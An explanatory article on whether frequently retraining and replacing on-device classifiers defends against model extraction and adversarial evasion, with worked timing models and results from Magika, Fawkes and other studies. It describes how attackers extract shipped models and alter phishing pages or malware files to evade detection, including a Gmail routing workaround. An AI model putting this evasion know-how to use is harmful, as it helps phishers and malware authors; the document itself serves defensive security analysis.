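# Frequent retraining and replacement of classifiers deployed on devices

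## How a classifier on a device is copied, attacked and replaced

An on-device classifier is a machine-learning model that runs on the user's hardware and sorts inputs into classes, such as phishing or legitimate. Web browsers, phones and antivirus programs use such models because a local check is fast and keeps the user's data on the device. However, everyone who installs the software, including attackers, gets a copy of the model. Attackers can extract the model from the program, study it for as long as they like and prepare inputs that it misclassifies.

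One response is rotation, where the vendor replaces the deployed model with a newly trained version, on a schedule or after a leak, hoping that attacks prepared against the old version will fail on the new one. Vendors retrain their models anyway because of concept drift, in which the inputs a classifier receives change over time and its accuracy falls even if nobody attacks it. Retraining as a defense is harder than retraining for drift, because it has to stay ahead of an attacker who downloads every update.

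### From features to a score

A simple classifier works from features, which are measurable properties of the input written as numbers. Training attaches a weight to each feature, choosing the weights so that the results match the correct answers on a large set of labelled examples. To classify a new input, the program multiplies each feature value by its weight, adds up the products and converts the sum L into a score between 0 and 1:

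L = w₀ + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

The v's are feature values, the w's are weights, and w₀ is a constant. If the score reaches a threshold, here 0.5, the program treats the input as suspect. Statisticians call this model logistic regression. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues recovered a slightly more complex version of the formula from a working phishing filter. In that version, one weight could apply to the product of up to four features.

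In this invented example, a web page imitates a bank's login screen. It asks for a password and tells the visitor to "verify" the account. It has no legal notice, and 80% of its links lead to other sites. The table shows the first version of a classifier, also invented, and the version that later replaces it.

| Feature | Weight in version 1 | Weight in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.0 | −2.8 |
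| Page asks for a password (0 or 1) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Page contains the word "verify" (0 or 1) | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Share of links that lead to other sites (0 to 1) | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Page carries a legal notice (0 or 1) | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Under version 1 the sum is −3.0 + 1.2 + 1.6 + (2.5 × 0.8) = 1.8, which gives a score of 0.86. The browser shows a warning.

Neural networks stack many such sums in layers and can have millions of weights. They often take raw pixels or bytes instead of hand-picked features, but a neural classifier still computes scores and applies a cut-off to them.

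### What the owner of a device can read

If the classifier runs on the vendor's server, an attacker can only query it, by repeatedly submitting a page, checking the verdict and changing the page. This is slower than reading the weights, but it can still work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. But the server's operator can watch for those queries and limit them.

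The owner of a device can debug a classifier on it, disassemble it and trace it while it runs, as Liang and colleagues point out. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defenses for such models, adds that anyone with physical access or privileged software access can copy the complete model from storage. Extraction means recovering a model's weights, features or rules from the software that contains it. Researchers have extracted the older form of the Chrome browser's phishing detector, and *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that the detector could still be extracted after Google added an image classifier.

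Vendors can encrypt the model file, but the program has to decrypt the model to run it. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an older survey of apps by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the rest. If every unprotected model counts as extractable, about four in five of the apps had models that could be extracted.

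The compact format in which apps usually ship models is also a weak obstacle to attackers. A model in this format can classify inputs but cannot compute gradients, which show how the score would shift with each small change to the input. The strongest attacks on neural networks need gradients. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) presents a tool that converts compact models back into a form that can compute gradients, and the tool succeeded on 92.6% of 244 models.

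### From detection to evasion

Suppose the phisher extracts version 1 and reads the first column of the table. The word "verify" adds 1.6 to the page's sum, and a legal notice would subtract 1.0. The phisher replaces the word with a synonym that has no weight and adds a notice. The sum drops from 1.8 to −0.8 and the score to 0.31. The visitor now sees no warning on a convincing bank page that still asks for a password.

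The altered page is an adversarial example: an input altered so that a model misclassifies it while it keeps its real function or meaning. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, write the condition as

M(x + δ) = t ≠ M(x), with d(x, x + δ) < ε

where M is the model, x the original input, δ the alteration, t the class the attacker wants, d a measure of distance and ε the largest distance allowed. The distance limit suits images, where a large change would be visible to people. It suits programs and web pages less well. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify file types and route attachments to the right malware scanner. They observe that a file which still does its damage after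 1,000 changed bytes is still malware. They count changed bytes all the same, as a rough measure of how hard the attack was, and confine the changes to bytes that the file can lose without breaking. For phishing and malware, then, the requirement that matters is that the page still deceives or the program still runs.

A white-box attack is one crafted with full access to the target model's weights. NIST reserves the term for attacks in which the attacker also knows the training data. An attacker who extracts a model does not get its training data, but the phisher described above did not need it.

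### What a new version can change

The vendor ships version 2. For the altered page, the sum becomes −2.8 + 1.4 + (3.0 × 0.8) − 0.3 = 0.7 and the score 0.67, so the warning appears again. Replacing the classifier worked here because the new version gives heavy weight to the outside links, which the phisher had not changed. If retraining had produced weights closer to the old ones, the altered page would have passed again.

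An adversarial example transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was crafted against. The survival rate is the share of attacks crafted on old versions of a classifier that still work on the new one. A vendor can change several things to try to lower it.

- The random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing it is the cheapest option. Ding and colleagues expect little from it, since models trained on the same data tend to converge and to share their weaknesses. For the toy classifier it would do almost nothing, because logistic regression has essentially one best set of weights.
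- New training data shifts what the model learns, and it also deals with drift. It can be slow and expensive to collect. For cases where a vendor has none, Ding and colleagues mix artificial data unrelated to the task into each class, with a different choice for each version, so that every version picks up its own irrelevant features.
- The architecture is the number, size and arrangement of a network's layers. Only a limited stock of designs performs well on a given task, and a different design does not by itself ensure low transfer.
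- The input features can change too. Magika took 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of each file, and Nasr and colleagues tested versions that took them from other positions.
- A secret can enter the preprocessing. The defense that Nasr and colleagues eventually put into Gmail scrambles the input with one round of the AES cipher, under a secret key, before the network receives it.

The secret key suits Gmail because Gmail's classifier runs on Google's servers. Nasr and colleagues state that an attacker with full access to the system could still succeed. On a phone, the key would have to ship inside the software, where an attacker who extracts the weights would also get the key. A new key in each release might still make old attacks fail, but it could not keep the current version private.

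### Stale attacks and stale copies

Rotation has two effects, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of both. Old attacks may stop working, which the survival rate measures. The attacker's old copy of the model also stops matching what devices run. How much this sets the attacker back depends on the re-attack time, which is the time needed to extract the new version and craft working attacks against it.

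The phisher inspects version 2 and finds that it gives heavy weight to outside links. Copying some of the linked material onto the phishing site cuts the share of outside links from 0.8 to 0.4, which lowers the sum to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. If this took a day and the update interval, the time between two releases, is a week, the vendor has gained one day of protection in seven. A survival rate of zero would not improve on that, since the phisher is no longer using old attacks. If the survival rate is high, the phisher can reuse old attacks without extracting the new version, so a long re-attack time gives no protection.

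Copies of old versions are still of some use to an attacker after attacks made against those versions stop working. The page with all three changes scores 0.14 under version 1 and 0.38 under version 2, and a page that fools both is more likely to fool version 3 than a page tuned to one of them. Ding and colleagues call this compound transfer, meaning the transfer of attacks crafted jointly against all earlier versions. Each replacement of an on-device classifier therefore gives the attacker another model to use in developing attacks.

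Ding and colleagues assume that the owner notices when a model leaks and then replaces it, so the newest version stays secret for a while. A classifier on a phone or in a browser can be copied as soon as it is released. Experiments in which the attacker never sees the new version can show how many old attacks still work, but not how long an attacker with a copy would need to find new ones. That time could be short, because DeMistify, a tool that *NeuroDeX* describes, automatically extracts models from mobile apps and got 82.73% of them to run. An attacker who has written such a script may only need to run it again after each update.

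Adoption lag is the time between an update's release and its installation on a given device. During this time, the phisher's first altered page still works on that device. Careful vendors use a staged rollout, releasing an update to progressively larger groups of devices while watching for faults, so the last groups wait longer. Rollback returns a device to an earlier version, either to undo a fault or because an attacker forces it. In both cases, attacks that worked against the earlier version work again.

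### Moving-target defense

The reasoning behind rotation comes from general computer security, where moving-target defense means continually changing a system so that what an attacker has learned about it stops being true. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to fault-tolerance research of the 1970s. It became a US research theme in August 2009, when NITRD, the federal program for networking and computing research, held a summit on five ideas that might change the balance between attackers and defenders. NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework* summarizes this one as "Attacks only work once if at all." According to the framework, systems stay the same for so long that attackers can take their time planning and spread the effort of an attack over many uses.

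Changing network addresses was one early form of moving-target defense. A server periodically gives each machine a new address, so a worm's prepared list of targets goes out of date. Randomizing memory layouts was far more successful. The operating system places parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attack that relies on a known position fails. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Focus in the Blur of Moving-Target Techniques*, date the first implementation of memory randomization to 2001, with Linux following in 2005 and Windows and Mac OS X in 2007.

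They conclude that the movement has to be comprehensive, timely and unpredictable. A defense that moves only some parts invites attacks on the fixed ones, as might retraining a model without changing its features. A move that comes after the attacker has finished is too late and can even do harm. For example, if an application stays on each of three platforms for longer than an attack takes, the attacker can choose the weakest platform. Attackers have a similar choice when devices are stuck on several old versions of a classifier.

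The analogy with memory layouts fails in two ways, both of which count against rotation. First, randomized memory protects a program only while its layout stays secret, and Okhravi and colleagues knew of no technique that could withstand an attacker able to read arbitrary memory. The vendor of an on-device classifier discloses the new model with every replacement. Second, memory randomization gives each machine its own layout, whereas ordinary rotation sends the same model to everyone. Rotation can stop attackers from reusing their work over time, but a model extracted from one device can still be used against every device running that version.

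Cho and colleagues warn that too long an interval between moves leaves time for an attack, while too short an interval wastes resources and disrupts service.

### Kinds of evidence

Direct evidence on defending on-device classifiers against adversarial examples is scarce. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 attack papers and 44 defense papers from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but none of the defense papers did. Their search required terms such as "on-device model" or "mobile AI", so it would miss work on classifiers in general, which includes most of the relevant experiments.

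Timing models take the re-attack time and update interval as inputs, so those values have to come from elsewhere. Controlled experiments are a good way to measure how often attacks survive retraining, because the researcher has both versions of the classifier and can run as many attacks as needed, but the simulated attackers may differ from real ones. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked uncertain. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimization methods common in research. These simpler attacks may survive retraining at quite different rates from optimized ones.

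Extractions of models from shipped products show that skilled people can do it, and sometimes how long it took. Antivirus and spam-filter records cover years of activity by real opponents, including the zero-hour window, the time between a threat's first appearance and the moment users are protected from it. However, these records don't separate the effect of faster updates from the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. Update logs and failure reports provide evidence about how long devices take to adopt an update and how much damage a faulty release can do. Estimates comparing the cost of extracting a model with the cost of training its replacement depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker's skill and tools.

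## What timing models say about replacing a model often

The formula below shows how the protection from rotation depends on the update interval, the re-attack time and the survival rate. It is an illustration and does not come from the literature, though published models of moving-target defense contain the same central term.

### Average attack success between two releases

Let T be the update interval, a the re-attack time, s the survival rate and w the white-box success rate, meaning the share of attacks that work on the model they were crafted against. When a new version comes out, the attacker has only old attacks, which work at rate s. The attacker starts extracting the new version at once and after time a has fresh attacks, which work at rate w until the next release. Old attacks therefore cover the first min(a, T) of the interval, and fresh ones cover the remaining max(0, T − a).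 Weighting each rate by its share of the interval gives

average attack success = s · min(a, T)/T + w · max(0, T − a)/T

Suppose w is 0.90 and s is 0.35, the rates Nasr and colleagues reported for the original Magika and a retrained copy. Suppose also that re-attack takes half a day, which is a guess. With weekly releases, the average is (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 6.5)/7, or about 0.86. The table covers other intervals and the case where the attacker needs only an hour.

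| Update interval | Average success, re-attack in half a day | Average success, re-attack in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 7 days | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 day | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Half a day | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1 hour | 0.35 | 0.35 |

When T is longer than a, the formula reduces to w − (w − s) · a/T, so the vendor's gain is proportional to a/T. Moving from weekly to daily releases multiplies the gain by seven, from 0.04 to about 0.28. An attacker who cuts the re-attack time from half a day to an hour by automating the work removes nearly all of that gain.

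Once T is no longer than a, the average equals s, and faster releases cannot lower it. The attacker never finishes work on the current version in time, but 35% of the old attacks still succeed. To lower s, the vendor has to make successive versions differ more. Rapid rotation might even raise s through compound transfer, because the attacker can use old versions as substitutes for the current one. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks crafted against many substitute models succeeded almost as often as attacks crafted against the target itself.

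The formula assumes that all devices update at once, which favors the vendor, because real devices lag and stay open to attacks on the version they still run. It also assumes that extraction starts at the moment of release, which is the worst case for the vendor. The least realistic assumption may be that attacks arrive evenly over time, because a phisher can wait after each release until new attacks are ready. With daily releases and a half-day re-attack time, a phisher who waits still succeeds 90% of the time but can attack during only half of each day.

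Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, found that the attacker's goal matters just as much for servers that move an application between operating systems. Moving the application hindered attackers who needed to keep control for some time, such as those trying to keep a service disrupted, but it could help attackers who needed only one quick compromise. They could wait until the application was running on a system they knew how to break. Phishing is closer to the second case, because the attacker needs the victim to type a password only once.

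The re-attack time will also vary from one release to the next. Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, treat it as random, so that the expected time under attack becomes E[max(T − a, 0)], the average of T − a over all cases where the attacker finishes before the next release. With this term the formula reads

average attack success = s + (w − s) · E[max(T − a, 0)]/T

In their simulations, Li and Zheng draw attack times from an exponential distribution, in which many attacks finish early and a few take very long. If the mean stays at half a day, average attack success is 0.66 with daily releases and 0.55 with half-daily releases, compared with 0.63 and 0.35 when every attack takes exactly half a day. Attacks that finish early add more exposure than late ones remove, because exposure cannot fall below zero. To bring the average down to 0.40, the vendor would need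 to release a model at intervals of slightly more than two hours.

### Regular or unpredictable releases

A vendor might hope to gain by making its release dates hard to predict. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents the standard model for studying this, a game devised for attacks that the victim does not notice. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a password, a cryptographic key or a server. Either can move at any time, at a fixed cost, and a move gives the mover control until the other side moves. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player can find out who is in control only by moving. A player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

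If both players are blind in this way, a player does best by moving at regular intervals from a random starting point. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that this beats every schedule with the same average rate in which each gap is an independent random draw. The outcome depends on whose moves cost less. Suppose a move costs the defender the equivalent of one hour of control and the attacker an hour and a half. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing pace, the defender moves every three hours and the attacker every four and a half. The attacker is in control a third of the time, but its moves cost as much as that control is worth. If the defender moves any faster, the attacker's moves cost more than they gain, so its best response is to stop playing.

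Regular timing is a poor choice for the defender if the attacker learns, on moving, when the defender last moved. The attacker can then work out the schedule and move immediately after the defender every time. The defender spends resources on moves but controls almost nothing, unless the interval is so short that controlling all of it wouldn't justify a move by the attacker. Exponentially distributed gaps solve this problem because the defender's next move is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was, so knowing when the defender last moved doesn't help the attacker. In simulations, a fixed wait followed by an exponential delay raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140% over purely exponential timing.

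This supports surprise releases only if the attacker has to spend resources to discover that the defender has moved. An attacker who owns a device with the classifier on it gets each update automatically. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, studied a modified game that fits this case better, in which the attacker sees the defender's moves at once and an attack takes a random amount of time to complete. They had password resets in mind, which an intruder notices at the next login. In this version the defender's best response is again a regular schedule, or no moves at all if moving takes too many resources.

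The formula above also suggests that irregular timing seems to offer little benefit for a model that ships to the attacker. If the gaps between releases alternate between a quarter of a day and one and three-quarter days, the vendor still averages one release a day. But an attacker who needs half a day can use fresh attacks for 1.25 days out of every two, compared with one day under regular daily releases, and average success rises from 0.63 to 0.69.

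Laszka and colleagues also proved that, against a regular schedule, the attacker should either attack immediately after each of the defender's moves or never attack. With a fixed re-attack time, attacking pays only if

B · (T − a) > C

where C is the cost of one attack and B is what the attacker earns per day while it works. Suppose that extracting a new version and crafting attacks costs as much as two days of the extra income they bring in, and takes half a day. Any interval shorter than two and a half days then makes the work unprofitable. This is probably the most encouraging result for rotation, because the vendor does not have to match the attacker's speed. It does require extraction to stay expensive, and an attacker who can sell fresh attacks to others may recover the cost quickly. Old attacks also keep working at rate s even if nobody extracts another model.

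If a vendor rotates models only to deter extraction, it has a reason to slow down and save money once attackers give up, which makes attacking worthwhile again. Laszka and colleagues found no equilibrium for some combinations of costs. Their model also includes many attackers who pick targets without regard to any one defender's schedule, which gives the defender a second reason to keep moving. Concept drift may similarly give classifier vendors a reason to keep replacing their models.

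### The cost of each release

Li and Zheng model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other observes it before responding. The defender commits to a rule for switching between system configurations and a waiting time before each switch. Each switch adds to the defender's loss. The attacker notices each switch immediately but has to guess the new configuration. The expected time under attack is therefore p · E[max(T − a, 0)], where p is the probability of guessing correctly.

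In the simulations, the defender's average cost fell as the number of configurations grew from 5 to 30, because guessing became harder. It also fell as attacks took longer. Only the effect of attack time applies to shipped classifiers. An attacker who can read the new model doesn't need to guess, so p is 1 no matter how many versions the vendor could have released.

Adding a release cost to the earlier formula shows how sharp the vendor's choice can be. Let m be the cost of a release and L the extra daily loss that fresh attacks cause compared with old ones. Per day, the vendor then bears

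(m + L · max(0, T − a))/T

If m is less than L · a, this is lowest when T equals a. Releasing more often costs more without preventing further losses, and releasing less often adds more in losses than it saves. If m is greater than L · a, the vendor does best by never rotating for security reasons. The re-attack time therefore determines both the best interval and whether rotation is worth paying for. If an attacker gets ten times faster, the vendor has to release ten times as often, and each release is worth only a tenth as much.

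Real trade-offs are less abrupt, since re-attack times vary. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020), a follow-up with a similar game, found that the best interval lengthens as the burden of moving is given more weight. Badly chosen settings can also make a system less secure, and *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, by Anderson and Mitchell, identified families of settings that do so.

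### Switching between classifiers at random

A vendor could keep several classifiers and choose between them at random instead of replacing one model with the next. *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning* (Roy, Chhabra and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this as a Stackelberg game. The defender has K classifiers and announces the probability of using each one next. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn, and picks one of K attacks. Each attack targets one classifier and reduces its accuracy to zero. Every other classifier keeps a fraction τ of its normal accuracy, so the attack does not transfer if τ = 1 and transfers perfectly if τ = 0. The defender's payoff is the expected accuracy minus the expected penalty for switching, and the attacker's payoff is the expected error rate.

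In equilibrium, the defender picks the probabilities that give the best result after the attacker has chosen the most damaging reply. If the loss from switching exceeds the accuracy it could save, the defender keeps the current classifier. In most other cases, with three classifiers and the same τ throughout, the defender uses each classifier with a probability inversely proportional to its accuracy, so the most accurate one is used least. These probabilities make all the attacks equally damaging, so the attacker gains nothing by concentrating on one target.

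If all K classifiers have the same normal accuracy q and switching is free, the equilibrium accuracy works out as

τ · q · (K − 1)/K

With q = 0.8 and τ = 0.6, the value is 0.32 for three classifiers, 0.43 for ten and never more than 0.48. Roy and colleagues saw the same diminishing returns when they simulated larger collections. Transfer sets the limit here, as the survival rate does for rotation, and adding classifiers does not raise it.

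In simulations with normal accuracies between 0.6 and 1, switching kept accuracy at up to 0.5, compared with zero against an attacker who knew which classifier was running. Switching worked best when attacks transferred poorly between classifiers and switching had little overhead. Roy and colleagues also simulated attackers who misjudge probabilities as people tend to, overestimating small ones and underestimating large ones. Accuracy was up to 25% higher against these attackers, so a defense designed for a fully rational attacker was usually good enough.

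They then tested real classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The support vector machine, logistic regression and neural network had normal accuracies of 92%, 90% and 99%. They crafted 100 adversarial images against each and again reported an accuracy of up to 0.5 with switching. This is hard to reconcile with the transfer rates they published. If those are attack success rates, as the value of 1.0 for each classifier against its own attack suggests, then images crafted against the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 93% of the time and the neural network 86%. An attacker using only those images would keep accuracy at or below about 0.14, whichever classifier was running. If the rates instead give the share of accuracy that survives, images crafted against the support vector machine would push accuracy slightly lower still. The simulations therefore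 support the scheme better than the MNIST test does.

The draw could stay secret even on a phone, since a phisher cannot know which classifier a particular victim's device will select. But the software would have to contain all K classifiers, so an attacker could extract them and craft one page that fools them all. The game does not include this option, because its attacker has to choose among attacks designed for single classifiers.

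### Attacks that re-randomization does not stop

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) examines defenses that rely on a random secret, such as the layout of a program's memory. It finds that how much it helps to change the secret repeatedly, instead of choosing it once, depends on the kind of attack. The right-hand column of the table adds the nearest equivalent for a classifier, which is an interpretation and not part of the paper's analysis.

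| Kind of attack | Gain from changing the secret | Nearest equivalent for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention: the attack does not depend on the secret | None | Old attacks that survive retraining |
| Deputy: the program itself applies the secret to the attacker's input | None | Running the shipped program to apply its own secret preprocessing |
| Brute force: the attacker tries every possibility | At most doubles the expected time | None needed, since the weights are readable |
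| Probing: one request reveals the secret | Some, if the change comes between the probe and the attack | Extracting the model from a device |
| Incremental: many requests reveal the secret piece by piece | Possibly large | Querying a classifier on a server |

Changing a memory layout after every guess only doubles the average number of tries a brute-force attack needs. One widely used form of memory randomization had only 16 bits of randomness for the relevant part of memory, or 65,536 possible positions. If the layout stays fixed, an attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs about 32,768 tries on average. If the layout changes after every guess, the attacker can't rule out any position, and the average rises to 65,536. Evans and colleagues cite an attack on a web server that succeeded in 216 seconds on average against a fixed layout. Constant re-randomization would have raised the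 average to about seven minutes.

Incremental attacks are different, because changing the secret wipes out partial progress. Evans and colleagues consider a four-byte key that an attacker can guess one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 1,024 probes if the key never changes. By their formula, changing the key every 100 probes raises the number needed for a 90% chance of success to about 250,000, and changing it every four probes raises it to about 40 billion. They regard changing it every 100 probes as ineffective. Very frequent changes can be practical in some systems. They cite an implementation that scrambled a program's instructions and replaced the keys every 100 milliseconds, which reduced speed by 14% on average.

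Re-randomization helps a classifier on a device less than one on a server, because it helps most when the attacker has to learn the secret slowly. Extracting a model from a device is more like a probe that reveals the whole secret at once. Evans and colleagues expect re-randomization to help against such probes only if the secret changes before the attacker can use what the probe revealed. For memory layouts, the defender can have as little time as a message takes to travel between attacker and server twice. A classifier vendor has longer, because the attacker still has to unpack the model and craft inputs, and this delay is the re-attack time a in the formula.

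Models also differ from memory layouts in how much added randomness helps. Each random bit added to a memory layout doubles the attacker's search. A neural network with millions of weights has far more possible versions than any memory layout, but this doesn't slow an attacker who reads the weights from a file. A new version of a shipped model can gain time only by taking a lot of work to unpack or by making new attacks harder to craft.

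Evans and colleagues describe an alternative that does not depend on secrecy. The defender runs two or more variants of a program side by side, gives them the same input and treats any difference in behavior as a sign of attack. If one variant uses only memory addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1, no single address can work in both, even if the attacker knows the arrangement. A vendor could likewise ship two classifiers and treat disagreement as suspicious. But an input that fools one classifier may also fool the other, and an attacker who has extracted both can search for such an input.

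## Experiments on ordinary retraining: how many old attacks still work

In ordinary retraining, successive versions of a classifier differ in their random seed, training data or architecture, but nobody trains the new version specifically to resist attacks on the old one. The most detailed experiment on how many attacks still work after such changes used Magika, Gmail's file-type classifier.

### Attacking Magika with full access

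Gmail first searches attachments for known malware signatures, then uses Magika and some simpler tools to pick a specialized scanner. If an attacker fools Magika, the file goes to the wrong scanner, and the attacker may never have to fool the right one. Google had published Magika's code and the weights Gmail used, so Nasr and colleagues could attack the production model with full access. Anyone who attacks a classifier on their own phone has the same access.

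The experiments used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika then supported. When the altered files did not have to keep working, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of them, and changing ten fooled it on nearly all. The experiments also tested attacks that kept the files working, on seven common formats including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. These attacks needed 13 bytes, less than 1% of Magika's input, to reach 90% success, and they succeeded every time when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

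Nasr and colleagues also sent an altered malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had to remove the .pdf extension first, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's verdict. The file still opened on one version of Linux, but other computers might not open it. This file-name rule therefore made the attack less practical, even though the neural network failed.

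### Retraining with another seed

Nasr and colleagues then tested the simplest defense, retraining Magika and keeping the new weights private. The attacker had a substitute model trained on similar data, with a different seed and a different order of examples. Attacks that were crafted on this substitute and changed ten bytes fooled the target 35% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues compare this with 90% for the white-box attack. The real drop may be larger, since the white-box attack had already reached 90% at five bytes. Either way, a new seed gave more protection here than Ding and colleagues expected, although attackers who change more bytes succeed more often.

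The attacker can also train more substitute models. Nasr and colleagues collected about 20 million files from GitHub and the malware-sharing site VirusTotal, trained models on them with different random seeds, and crafted attacks to fool all the models at once. Adding even a second model helped considerably, and an attacker would get another model with every update if an on-device classifier were rotated. With many models, the success rate approached that of a direct attack, and the attacker had to change fewer bytes.

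### Other ways to change the model

Nasr and colleagues then tested larger changes and let the attacker adapt to each one. Attacks crafted on a single substitute model transferred less well when the defender changed the architecture than when it changed the random seed. The attacker responded by training a varied set of substitutes, each with one to four convolutional layers, one to four fully connected layers and at least 95% accuracy. Attacks crafted against the whole set transferred better, although Nasr and colleagues say that even these could not guarantee evasion if the defender had a lot of computing power.

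The next defense had the model read bytes from secret positions, which could be a few hundred bytes away from the usual ones. A single substitute that read the wrong positions approximated the target poorly, so the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions, which raised the attack's success rate above 90%. The attacker could reduce the computing needed by sending probe files to the target and using its classifications to narrow down the positions. On a phone, the attacker could skip this work, because the positions would be in the program's code.

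Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Nasr and colleagues trained private versions of Magika on attacks that changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Each version resisted attacks of the size it was trained on, but attacks that changed more bytes almost always succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with 10-byte training and to below 90% with 15-byte training. Nasr and colleagues took this defense no further because an attacker can train substitute models the same way. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks crafted on adversarially trained models can transfer better than attacks crafted on ordinary ones. A vendor that ships an adversarially trained classifier may therefore make the next version easier to attack.

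They also tried similarity unpairing, which makes the gradients of the public and private models point in different directions. They trained the public model for ten more passes through the data, minimizing

loss = classification error + λ · gradient similarity

where λ sets how much weight the similarity term gets. Accuracy hardly changed, and attacks crafted on the public model alone transferred less well. But an attacker who trained more substitutes with the same formula needed far fewer changed bytes to reach 90% success. The method also assumes that one of the two models stays private, which is never true of a classifier that ships to users.

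### A secret key on a server and on a phone

The keyed AES defense that Google deployed in Gmail scrambles Magika's input in blocks of 16 bytes, and the network trains on the scrambled bytes. One round of AES left accuracy largely intact and added less than a microsecond per file, but more rounds made the model much less accurate. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitute models, each with its own key and seed, but the attacker still had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes errors.

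Secret byte positions failed as a defense because there were so few plausible choices that an attacker could cover them with substitutes. AES has far too many keys for that, so the protection depends on keeping the key secret. On a phone, where the owner could read the key, white-box attacks would work again.

Compact model formats fail to prevent gradient attacks on devices for a similar reason. SafetyCore is a Google component that classifies images on Android phones. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) shows that its model comes with the values needed to convert the 8-bit weights back, at least approximately. A conversion tool used these values to build a copy of the model that gradient attacks could work on.

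The Gmail results suggest that few old attacks would survive a new key in every release, but the re-attack time would probably stay the same. In the earlier example with daily releases and a half-day re-attack time, cutting the survival rate from 0.35 to zero only lowers average attack success from 0.63 to 0.45. Giving each device its own key would prevent an attacker from using one extracted model against everyone, but the vendor would have to train a different model for every device, because each network has to be trained for its key. It is also uncertain whether the method would work for phishing pages or photographs. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it works for Magika because file types differ so much, and that harder tasks might lose more accuracy.

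### Attacks on older generations of models

The Magika experiments compare models of the same period, whereas *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attacks still work after years of progress in the field. They took four image classifiers available in 2015, trained on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs), and crafted images to fool all four. The attack cut the group's top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses, from 93% to zero. The researchers then ran the same images on models published between December 2015 and October 2020.

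The table shows some of the results for top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess. The last column gives the drop as a share of the accuracy on clean images.

| Model | Published | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% | 89% |
| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 79% | 15% | 81% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% | 69% |
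| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% | 42% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% | 68% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% | 52% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% | 31% |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes nearly ineffective against later models. This is fair for top-5 accuracy, which fell only from 97% to 86% for ViT-16. By the stricter measure, five-year-old attacks still reduced the most resistant model's accuracy by almost a third. The model from May 2019 also lost much more accuracy than the one from May 2018, so newer models were not always more resistant.

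Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' main experiments concern facial recognition. They tested Fawkes and LowKey, tools that alter a user's photos before the user posts them online, so that a recognition system trained on the photos fails to identify the user later. Here the user is the attacker, and the company that collects the photos is the defender. The experiments used photos of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom served in turn as the protected user. Against an older recognition model, the tools raised the error rate for the protected user from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

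Newer models undid much of this protection. The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially affected only the model it was built to fool. An update in April 2021 produced a 100% error rate on a newer target and also worked against several other models, but it failed against MagFace, which had been published the month before. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed, with an error rate of only 16%, against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces.

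Users can't update the alterations on photos that companies have already collected. The Fawkes update had completely defeated one model, but that model's error rate was just 6% when half of a user's photos carried the old alterations and half the new ones.

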